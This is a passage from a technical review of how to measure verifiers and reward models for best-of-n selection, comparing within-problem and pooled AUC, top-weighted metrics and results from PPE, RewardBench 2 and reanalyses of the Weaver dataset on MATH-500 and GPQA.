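If the scores are random, the standard deviation of the AUC within one problem is 0.19 for five correct and five wrong solutions, and 0.32 for nine and one. In the first case it would be only 0.10 if the 25 pairs of correct and wrong solutions were independent, but each solution appears in five pairs. Averaging over 100 such problems reduces the standard deviation to 0.019, so an AUC of 0.53 could still easily be chance. In one experiment, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 usable tasks with up to ten attempts each, and calculated that they could reliably detect only an AUC of about 0.554 or more.

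Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, because resampling individual solutions would treat ten solutions to one problem as being as informative as one solution to each of ten problems. The usual procedure is to draw as many problems as the test contains, with replacement, keep all the solutions to each, recalculate the AUC, and repeat perhaps 2,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Bulut's pooled AUC of 0.849 has an interval from 0.735 to 0.919, even though it is based on 1,024 solutions. In the full data, 94% of the wrong solutions came from 22 problems.

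A score that uses only the problem is a useful baseline for any pooled AUC. Bulut used the success rate of the other solutions, but this also depends on whether the solution being scored is correct. In the two-problem example, a correct solution to the easy problem scores 8/9, because eight of the other nine are correct, and the wrong solution scores 9/9. On the hard problem, the correct solution scores 0 and the wrong ones score 1/9. Every wrong solution outscores every correct solution to the same problem, so the within-problem AUC is 0, and the pooled AUC is 0.81 instead of the 0.90 from a score that uses only the problem. The right baseline for within-problem AUC is still 0.5, the value for a score with no information about which solutions to a problem are correct.

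Mixing generators causes a similar confusion. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven models that each attempted the same software issues once. A score based only on which model made the attempt had a within-issue AUC of 0.724, while predictors that read the agent's work reached about 0.61. When a weaker model had succeeded and a stronger one had failed, those predictors ranked the two attempts correctly only 42% of the time, so they were largely recognising the stronger model. Preferring the stronger model is sensible when the candidates come from several models, but it doesn't help when they all come from one, and the AUC should then be calculated separately for each generator.

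### When pooled AUC is the right measure

Comparisons between problems matter for deciding which problems to answer, leave unanswered or pass to a person. The scorer that reads only the problem is very good at this. In the two-problem example, answering only the problem with a score of 0.9 gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with 50% for answering both. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* draws the same distinction for code. Its predictors were better at finding problems whose programs needed testing than at choosing among programs for the same problem, and it recommends reporting both pooled and within-problem AUC.

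For decisions about abstaining, the AUC should cover only the answers that the system would return, one per problem. The AUC over all samples can be misleading because best-of-n returns the highest-scoring solution. If 2% of wrong solutions get a score of 0.99, they hardly affect the AUC over all samples. But with 100 samples per problem, the highest score is at least 0.99 on about 87% of the problems that the generator can't solve, so a high score is no longer a good reason to answer.

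Information about difficulty can also guide how many solutions to draw. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of a solution was informative about the problem, while certainty near the end was more informative about the solution. They used the early part to decide how many solutions to draw and the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. Accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for majority voting over 256 solutions, and the method generated 82.4% fewer tokens. All of the saving came from drawing fewer solutions. Plain majority voting over the same reduced samples had an accuracy of 78.44%.

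Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the value of the two kinds of information for coding agents by replaying recorded attempts. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162 of 500 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The policy used each task's average token use from the recordings, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Stopping unpromising attempts early was much less useful. In a simulation with another agent, it increased the number of solved tasks only once the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the real predictors had early within-task AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

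## Which reward-model metrics predict best-of-n accuracy

For a given π, AUC determines best-of-two accuracy on a problem, while accuracy at larger n depends on the shape of the ROC curve. The earlier verifiers with equal AUC and very different best-of-32 accuracy were invented examples, and the ROC curves of real reward models may differ less in shape. If reward models with a higher AUC usually also have a steeper curve at the far left, AUC will still rank them roughly by best-of-n accuracy. Benchmarks that apply several measures to many reward models can test this. Most of these reward models learned from preferences between responses instead of final-answer labels, but best-of-n uses their scores in the same way.

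### Three measures of the same scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. A full training run for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for measurements that need little compute and predict the result of training. They introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

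Part of PPE uses five benchmarks with checkable answers, including MATH. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B each wrote 32 responses per prompt. Frick and colleagues removed prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses and kept up to 128 prompts per model. Every remaining MATH prompt has between 4 and 28 correct responses out of 32, so a perfect verifier would always succeed at best-of-32. The filter also removes problems with only one correct response out of 32, where the far left of the ROC curve matters most and AUC is least informative.

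They compute three measures from the scores:

- The best-of-k curve gives the average accuracy of the top-scored response among k, for k from 1 to 32.
- For AUC, they first rescale the scores within each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then pool the responses to all prompts.
- For pair accuracy, they draw five pairs of a correct and a wrong response to each prompt and count how often the correct one scores higher.

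Pair accuracy estimates within-problem AUC, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Each prompt has five pairs, so all prompts count equally in the average. With 512 prompts, the random error is about 0.01.

The rescaled AUC still mostly compares responses to different prompts, so it can be below 1 even when the ranking within each prompt is perfect. Suppose a verifier perfectly ranks ten solutions to each of two problems, with evenly spaced scores. Eight solutions are correct on the easy problem and two on the hard one. After rescaling, the lowest-scoring correct solution to the easy problem scores 2/9, while the highest-scoring wrong solution to the hard problem scores 7/9. Only 82 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.82 even though best-of-n always picks a correct solution when one is available.

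### Rankings on MATH

The PPE appendix also reports a best-of-k score on MATH for each reward model, based on up to 32 responses. This summary score differs from the accuracy at exactly k = 32. These ten reward models have all three measures.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Rescaled AUC | Best-of-k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.607 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.73 | 0.718 | 0.552 |
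| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.70 | 0.691 | 0.538 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.71 | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.659 | 0.508 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.678 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.65 | 0.660 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.617 | 0.481 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.582 | 0.462 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 0.50 | 0.528 | 0.349 |

Across the 14 reward models with both an AUC and a best-of-k score, including four not in the table, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. Both rankings have the same top three, and no model's position differs by more than three places. Pair accuracy predicts the best-of-k ranking about as well as AUC does. For the ten models in the table, its rank correlation with the best-of-k score is 0.93, compared with 0.94 for AUC.

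Much of this agreement comes from the wide range of quality among the reward models. The same five models rank fourth to eighth by both measures, with AUCs between 0.659 and 0.678, but the rank correlation among those five is only 0.20. AUC separates good reward models from poor ones here, but it's little help in choosing between two whose AUCs differ by 0.02.

The appendix gives accuracy at exactly 32 responses only as averages over the five tests. When these are also averaged over the four generators, their rank correlation with AUC is 0.90, but there are some clear exceptions. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has a lower AUC than InternLM2-7B-Reward (0.550 against 0.569) but a best-of-32 accuracy 6.7 points higher. On MBPP-Plus, a coding test, NaiveVerbosityModel, which strongly prefers longer responses, has a much lower AUC than Nemotron (0.330 against 0.506)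 but almost the same best-of-k score (0.568 against 0.567).

A reward model's rank can depend more on which model generated the responses than on the choice of measure. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks second of 14 on Haiku's responses and tenth on Llama's, by both AUC and best-of-32 accuracy.

Best-of-32 accuracy is noisy when each prompt has only 32 samples, because each prompt then gives a single success or failure. With 512 prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points. AUC uses many comparisons per prompt, so it can be less noisy when samples are scarce, though it measures selection less directly.

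### A correlation of 0.87 and similar scores with different results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the link with far more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including 183 math prompts. In all but one area, a reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. If the wrong responses are random draws, this accuracy is the chance that a correct response outscores k = 3 wrong ones, which lies between AUC³ and AUC. This accuracy therefore gives more weight than AUC does to the left of the ROC curve. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, reports the same kind of score alongside pair accuracy and calls it stricter, because one wrong response ranked too high fails the whole prompt.

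Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses per prompt on seven other tests, including GSM8K and MATH, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response. The correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance was 0.87. Scores on the math part of the benchmark predicted performance especially well on GSM8K, MATH and a coding test.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came to a more sceptical conclusion. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each reward model in turn played the part of the truth, and the other nine were imperfect copies of it. For every such pair they measured the copy's pair accuracy and the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

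(quality when selecting with the copy − quality without selection) / (quality when selecting with the truth − quality without selection).

Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and results of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They call the relationship weak and stress that reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results.

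The two findings are compatible. With a correlation of 0.87, the standard deviation of best-of-16 results among reward models with the same benchmark score is still √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49 times that among all reward models. If the overall standard deviation were 5 points, theirs would be about 2.5. The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. If their benchmark scores were spread only a third as widely and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.51. The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, while Wen and colleagues' ten shared a base model and differed only in their training labels.

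Errors of different shapes can produce the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues start from a simple model in which a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both bell-shaped. If the standard deviations are σ_q for quality and σ_z for noise, the expected share of a high score that reflects real quality is

d = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²).

In this model, pair accuracy determines d through d = sin²[180° × (accuracy − ½)]. At an accuracy of 0.75, half of any gain in score is real, however strong the selection. The experiments didn't always follow this. At similar accuracies, real quality hardly fell with stronger selection when one reward model was treated as the truth, but it fell for nearly every copy when another was. Noise concentrated among the highest scores would cause such a decline, as with the rare wrong solutions that outscore every correct one.

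The choice of test prompts also had a large effect. Accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. A general benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for a test on math. Using responses from the same generator brought no consistent improvement. This is surprising because the rankings in PPE changed so much with the generator, though Wen and colleagues' reward models differed less from one another.

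### Reinforcement learning needs more than the right order

In best-of-n, a reward model that ranks all responses to a prompt correctly always picks one of the best available. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and show that the same reward model can work poorly for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a language model is likely to write, training has little reason to prefer one over another. The relevant quantity is the reward variance on a prompt x,

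Var = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two random responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The verifier that scored every correct solution 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has an AUC of 1 and very little variance. Multiplying all its scores by a constant would fix that, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

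The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked responses perfectly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Five others had accuracies of only 59% to 66% on the language model's own responses, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised true reward significantly more slowly than training with these five. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where training on an inaccurate reward model stops helping sooner and can eventually lower true reward.

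Malik and colleagues found a similar difference between selection and training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, their benchmark identified the poor models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts.

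Frick and colleagues used DPO to train a language model with each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models. AUC and pair accuracy predicted people's preferences better than the best-of-k measures did, so a metric that predicts training results can be the wrong one for best-of-n, and vice versa. However, the study covered only nine reward models, and DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which may make high-scoring bad responses less of a danger than in PPO.

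### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that AUC is an incoherent measure of classification performance because it gives false positives and false negatives different relative weights for different classifiers.

The best threshold for a verifier that accepts or rejects solutions depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong solution compared with rejecting a correct one. At the best threshold, accepting a solution is as bad on average as rejecting it, so each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the harms of the two errors. For example, if 20% of the solutions with exactly the threshold score are correct, accepting a wrong solution must be a quarter as bad as rejecting a correct one, and if 80% are correct, it must be four times as bad.

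When the costs are unknown, one can average the loss over many possible cost ratios. Hand shows that AUC is such an average, with thresholds weighted by how often the classifier gives each score. If many of a verifier's scores fall where 20% of solutions are correct, AUC gives the corresponding cost ratio a large weight. For another verifier, it may give most weight to a ratio of four. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person, because the costs should come from the problem. His alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed distribution of costs for all classifiers.

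Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem arises from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen item and treat all cost proportions as equally likely. With π as the share of correct solutions, the expected loss is then

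L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + ½[π² + (1 − π)²],

which falls in a straight line as AUC rises, with the same assumptions for every classifier. They also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't touch the reading of AUC as the chance that a correct item outranks a wrong one.

Best-of-n sets no threshold, and returning a wrong solution is equally bad whichever verifier chose it. If each sampled solution is correct with probability π, best-of-two improves accuracy over a single sample by π(1 − π)(2·AUC − 1), which equals ½ − L. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about the ranking of a random pair of responses, counting ½ when only one of the two rewards gives a tie. This error equals L if the true reward only marks responses as right or wrong and no two learned scores are equal.

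The objection applies again when a system may decline to answer or uses rejection sampling, because both need a threshold. Hand also repeats an older warning that fully applies to best-of-n. When two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area can be worse in the region that matters. He expects crossings to be common between similar classifiers, and cites a study in which one classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

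### Measures that weight the top of the ranking

Several measures give more weight to the highest scores. Partial AUC, which Hand mentions as a modification of AUC, covers only part of the ROC curve. For best-of-n, the useful part is the left, up to some false positive rate F₀:

partial AUC = (1/F₀) ∫₀^F₀ T(F) dF.

The p-norm push, which Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, analyse as a training loss, penalises high-scoring wrong items. In its simplest form, it takes the share of correct solutions that each wrong solution outscores, raises it to the power p and averages:

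push loss = ∫₀¹ (1 − T(F))^p dF.

With p = 1 this is 1 − AUC. A larger p concentrates the penalty on wrong solutions that outscore many correct ones.

The three hypothetical verifiers from the best-of-n analysis show how these metrics behave. Verifier A scores 60% of correct solutions above every wrong one, and the rest have the same score distribution as wrong solutions. Verifier B gives correct solutions the same score distribution as the top 40% of wrong ones. Verifier C works like A, but scores only 30% of correct solutions above every wrong one. Base accuracy is 0.3.

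| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| One correct against three wrong | 0.700 | 0.544 | 0.475 |
| One correct against seven wrong | 0.650 | 0.307 | 0.388 |
| Partial AUC, F up to 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.125 | 0.335 |
| Push loss, p = 4 (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 61.4% | 50.1% | 47.3% |
| Best-of-8 accuracy | 82.6% | 51.7% | 63.8% |

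All the top-weighted measures separate A from B. But partial AUC and the push loss also rank C above B, which is correct for best-of-8 but wrong for best-of-4. The right amount of weight on the top depends on n, and these two measures put too much there for best-of-4. Comparing one correct solution with n − 1 wrong ones gives the right order in both cases here.

Search engines use other top-weighted measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives 1 if the first good result is at the top, ½ if it is second, and so on, while NDCG adds up the quality of all results with smaller weights further down the list. Wen and colleagues tested both with five responses per prompt. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.650 for MRR and 0.655 for NDCG, compared with 0.656 for ordinary pair accuracy on the same responses. It was only 0.173 for expected calibration error, which ignores order. These results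 are evidence against top-weighting at small n, but they are little evidence about n = 1,000, because five responses per prompt can't show much about the top 1% of scores.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where someone will pick the K highest-scoring items. It recommends measuring the share of correct items among those K if K is known, and AUC if K is uncertain. In best-of-n, K is always 1, but the number of candidates, n, may be uncertain. If n is known, the most direct measure is best-of-n accuracy itself, estimated from a pool much larger than n so that each problem contributes many possible sets of candidates.

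A large pool of sampled solutions per problem is often too expensive, and top-weighted measures are noisy with a smaller one. With 16 wrong solutions to a problem, partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of F = 0.1 depends on only the one or two of them that score highest. Within-problem AUC uses all 16, so it is preferable when n is small or undecided, and for a first comparison of many verifiers. For large n, or for problems with few correct solutions, the top of the ranking matters enough to justify the extra samples.

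Reporting both kinds of measure takes little extra work once the scores exist. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) does so for a probe that predicts which next token will lead a model to a better result. Its main measure is AUC over pairs of tokens that could continue the same text. It also reports Regret@1, the value lost by taking the probe's top choice instead of the best one. For solutions that are either right or wrong, average Regret@1 equals coverage minus best-of-n accuracy.

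## Many reward models scoring the same MATH-500 and GPQA solutions

Frick and colleagues' benchmark left out the problems that a generator rarely solves, which are the hardest ones for selection. The public dataset released with *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) keeps such problems. *Weaver* introduced a way to combine many weak verifiers into one strong one, and the dataset contains the solutions and scores behind it. Two papers from late 2026 reanalysed this data, and some of their results conflict with the original ones.

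The release has 100 solutions to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems and 646 GPQA science questions, from Llama generators with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Up to 33 verifiers scored the solutions. Some are reward models from public leaderboards, and the rest are judges, which are ordinary language models that reason about a solution and then give a yes-or-no verdict. Only verifiers with at most 8 billion parameters scored the 8B generator's solutions.

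### Estimating AUC from agreement

Averaging the scores treats all verifiers as equally good, but the best and worst small verifiers differed in accuracy by 37 points on average. Learning better weights normally takes many labelled solutions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how good each verifier is from how often it agrees with the others.

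They first turn every score into a yes-or-no vote. Let π be the share of correct solutions in the whole dataset, and let verifier i have true and false positive rates Tᵢ and Fᵢ. If two verifiers make independent errors on correct solutions and on wrong ones, the chance that both accept a solution is

π·T₁·T₂ + (1 − π)·F₁·F₂.

Subtracting the product of their overall acceptance rates gives the covariance of their votes:

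cov₁₂ = π(1 − π)(T₁ − F₁)(T₂ − F₂).

For yes-or-no votes, T − F equals 2·AUC − 1, so good verifiers agree more often than chance would predict. With three verifiers, the covariances determine each AUC without any labels beyond those needed for π:

(2·AUC₁ − 1)² = cov₁₂·cov₁₃ / [π(1 − π)·cov₂₃].

Suppose π is 0.5 and three verifiers have AUCs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their pairwise covariances are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, and the formula gives 0.6² for the first verifier, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.8. Because this value is squared, it doesn't show whether a verifier is better or worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most of them are better. Weaver fits all pairs of verifiers at once and estimates T and F separately.

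The estimates are inaccurate when verifiers share errors. If shared errors raise the covariance between the second and third verifiers from 0.02 to 0.08, the estimated AUCs become 0.65, 0.90 and 0.70, so the first verifier looks like the worst when it is actually the best. The covariances also come from all problems together, so they estimate a pooled AUC, and a verifier that mostly recognises easy problems can get a large weight.

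Weaver then scores each solution by its estimated log-odds of being correct:

log[π/(1 − π)] + Σ log(T/F) + Σ log[(1 − T)/(1 − F)],

where the first sum runs over the verifiers that accept the solution and the second over those that reject it. A verifier with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 adds 1.39 when it accepts, and one with T = 0.6 and F = 0.4 adds 0.41. The solution with the highest total wins.

The method still needs some labels, and the team used the answers to 1% of the questions, or five to ten questions, to estimate π and choose the thresholds for the votes. They also discarded verifiers that accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the dataset itself was similarly imbalanced.

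These preparations strongly affect accuracy. On GPQA with the 70B generator, accuracy was 52.0% with a threshold of 0.5 for every reward model, 67.1% with thresholds set using 1% of the labels, and 72.7% with 5%. In another test in the same paper, accuracy was 72.7% with 1%, so it's unclear how many labels the best result needs. Keeping all the verifiers also gave 52.0%. The agreement method still uses scarce labels better than logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights from labels, which reached only 55.9% with 1% of them.

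### Results for two generators

Each method in this table chooses among 100 solutions, except in the first row.

| Method | MATH-500, 8B | GPQA, 8B | MATH-500, 70B | GPQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 49.8% | 28.3% | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority voting | 69.0% | 30.5% | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Top reward model | 73.8% | 25.4% | 78.2% | 49.7% |
| Average of ten top reward models | – | – | 75.4% | 41.3% |
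| Weaver | 80.0% | 47.1% | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Coverage | 99.2% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 81.0% |

The top reward model on RewardBench, a leaderboard based mostly on preferences between responses, improves accuracy by 24 points on the 8B generator's MATH-500 solutions. On the same generator's GPQA solutions, the solutions it scores highest are correct less often than random ones. Averaging ten leading reward models also does worse than picking at random on the 70B generator's solutions to both MATH-500 and GPQA.

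The coverage figures for GPQA are misleading because the questions are multiple choice. A generator that guessed at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, and 100 guesses would almost certainly include the correct option. This explains why the 8B generator has higher coverage than the 70B one, even though its individual solutions are much less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues interpret high coverage as a sign that a model often "knows" the answer. That's reasonable for MATH-500, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but much less reasonable for GPQA.

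Weaver's lead also varies between analyses in the paper. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted curves to accuracy at different numbers of samples, averaged over five runs. For the 8B generator on MATH-500, Weaver's curve levels off at 74%, below the 80.0% in the table, and the curve for a plain average of the verifiers levels off at 75%. On GPQA, Weaver still leads the plain average, 45% to 37%.

### Wrong solutions that convince most judges

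Weaver's approach relies on many verifiers rarely accepting the same wrong solution. Iyengar checked this with the verdicts of eight judges on the 70B generator's solutions. On MATH-500, 11,015 solutions were wrong, and a third of them were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong solutions, so if the judges' errors were independent, only about 15% of wrong solutions would be accepted by six or more.

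If the judges' errors were independent, the number of judges that accept a solution would have an AUC of about 0.98. Shared errors lower this AUC. Iyengar tested a simpler rule: take the majority verdict of several calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct MATH-500 solutions and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The verdict's AUC was 0.71 in both cases.

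For a given π, the share of accepted solutions that are correct depends only on the ratio F/T. On MATH-500, using the majority vote of nine calls multiplied F by 1.052 and T by 1.026, so the ratio got slightly worse. When Iyengar picked a random solution from those the majority accepted, the extra calls changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the extra calls multiplied F by 0.75 and T by 1.07, and accuracy improved. Judges agreed on wrong solutions less often on GPQA, even though its questions are harder for the generator.

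Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that when at least 20 of their verifiers agreed about a GPQA solution, the verdict was right 91% of the time. This is consistent with Iyengar's result because the reliability of agreement depends on how common correct solutions are. Suppose that 90% of correct solutions and a third of wrong ones are accepted by at least six judges. If 78% of solutions are correct, as for the 70B generator on MATH-500, a solution accepted by at least six judges has a 91% chance of being correct. On a problem where only 5% of solutions are correct, the chance is 12%.

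### When the generator changes

A verifier trained or tuned on one generator's solutions is often used to score another's. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 solutions from the 8B and 70B generators. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong solutions from the 70B generator more often than wrong solutions from the 8B generator. Reward models therefore seem more likely to accept wrong solutions when they come from stronger generators.

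Iyengar then reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct solutions passed. The 70B generator's wrong solutions now passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. This stronger generator's solutions had been scoring higher overall, whether they were correct or wrong.

To see the effect of such a shift, suppose the scores for each generator's correct solutions and for its wrong ones are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker generator's correct solutions have a mean score of 1 and its wrong ones a mean of 0. The stronger generator's means are half a point higher, at 1.5 and 0.5.

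| Generator and threshold | T | F | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, threshold 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Stronger, threshold 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Stronger, threshold 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The verifier's ranking hasn't changed, and neither has best-of-n accuracy for a given π, but with the threshold kept at 0.5 the verifier would seem to have become much too lenient. AUC is therefore better than accuracy at a threshold for comparing a verifier's performance on two generators, as long as the AUC is computed separately for each.

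Iyengar's test compares only one point on each ROC curve, where T is 0.9, but best-of-n with many samples depends on the far left of the curve. The result shows no general tendency for the stronger generator's mistakes to be harder to detect at that point, but individual reward models may still rank the two generators' solutions quite differently.

Verifiers that only pass or fail a solution have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used a larger set of tests to identify wrong programs written for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Here the stronger generator's mistakes really are harder for the verifier to catch, and the rate of wrong programs passing has to be measured again for each generator.

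### Weaver's stored scores on GPQA

The release also includes Weaver's combined score for each solution. Iyengar used it to choose among 4 to 64 of the 70B generator's solutions. This gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, in line with the 93.4% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for 100 solutions. On GPQA it gave about 43%, far below their 72.1%. Accepting or rejecting solutions with a single judge call did better, at 46% to 49%.

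Iyengar concludes that a strong scorer doesn't always select well. But 43% is almost exactly the accuracy of a single solution, 42.9%, so the stored GPQA scores seem to contain hardly any information about which solutions are correct. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same for the 8B generator, where the stored Weaver score has an AUC of 0.51 on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 47.1% accuracy with that generator, nearly 19 points above a single solution, which a score with no information could not achieve.

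The most likely explanation for the 43% accuracy is that the stored GPQA scores come from a different version of Weaver than the published results. Poor thresholds or unfiltered verifiers would lower accuracy, but in the team's own tests accuracy was still 52.0% with either problem, so neither alone explains the 43%. The two reanalyses don't explain the difference, so for now the low figure is evidence about the released scores but little evidence about the method.

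### AUC where correct solutions are rare

Bae also computed the AUC of eight individual reward models on the 8B generator's solutions, both over all problems and over only the hard ones, which the generator solves less than 20% of the time.

| Reward model | MATH-500, all | MATH-500, hard | GPQA, all | GPQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Eurus PRM | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
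| GRM | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| InternLM2 Reward 7B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| QRM | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Skywork Reward | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| URM | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Of the eight reward models, only the Qwen process reward model clearly separates correct from wrong solutions on hard MATH-500 problems. None does much better than chance on hard GPQA questions.

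These AUCs are pooled over problems, which can disadvantage reward models trained on pairs of responses. The two models with the highest AUCs on MATH-500 were trained with cross-entropy instead. But both are also process reward models made for math, so the training loss may not be the reason they scored highest.

Restricting the test to hard problems also removes most of the AUC that a reward model gains by recognising easy ones. This alone could explain the fall from about 0.57 to 0.52 on GPQA, even if reward models are no worse at comparing solutions to the same question.

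The overall AUC is also a weak measure of performance on hard problems because they have few correct solutions. For the 8B generator, hard problems account for 24% of MATH-500 but only about 5% of the correct solutions, so about 95% of the pairs in the overall AUC involve a correct solution to an easier problem. Half of the GPQA questions are hard by the same definition.

A reward model with an AUC near 0.5 is almost useless for best-of-two selection. If π is 0.1, a second sample adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when the within-problem AUC is 0.52 and 4.7 points when it is 0.76.

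The highest scores matter most when n is larger, and Bae tested them with thresholds that accept about 5% of wrong solutions. The generator made two attempts per problem on average and stopped working on a problem once the verifier accepted a solution. The test used problems that the generator solves less than 30% of the time, 173 from MATH-500 and 414 from GPQA.

| Problems | Verifier | Ended with a correct solution | Ended with a wrong solution |
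|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Perfect | 25.6% | 0% |
| | Qwen PRM | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| | InternLM2 Reward 7B | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| GPQA | Perfect | 23.3% | 0% |
| | Qwen PRM | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| | ArmoRM | 1.0% | 7.8% |

On MATH-500, 64% of the solutions the Qwen model accepted were correct, compared with 13% of all solutions. On GPQA, only 11% of the solutions ArmoRM accepted were correct, compared with 12% of all solutions, so its acceptance didn't help identify correct solutions.

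Part of the difficulty on GPQA may come from the labels. A generator that answers a four-option question correctly less than 20% of the time does worse than guessing, and many of its correct answers are probably lucky. Even a verifier that judged the reasoning perfectly could therefore have an AUC near 0.5. Lucky answers are much rarer on MATH-500, but most of the reward models had trouble with the hard problems there too.

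More attempts don't make up for a weak verifier. With 16 attempts per problem on the same MATH-500 set, a perfect verifier found a correct solution to 97.7% of the problems. InternLM2 accepted a correct solution on 11.7% and a wrong one on 53.0%. Even with the Qwen model, 38.4% of the problems ended with a wrong solution and 46.0% with a correct one.
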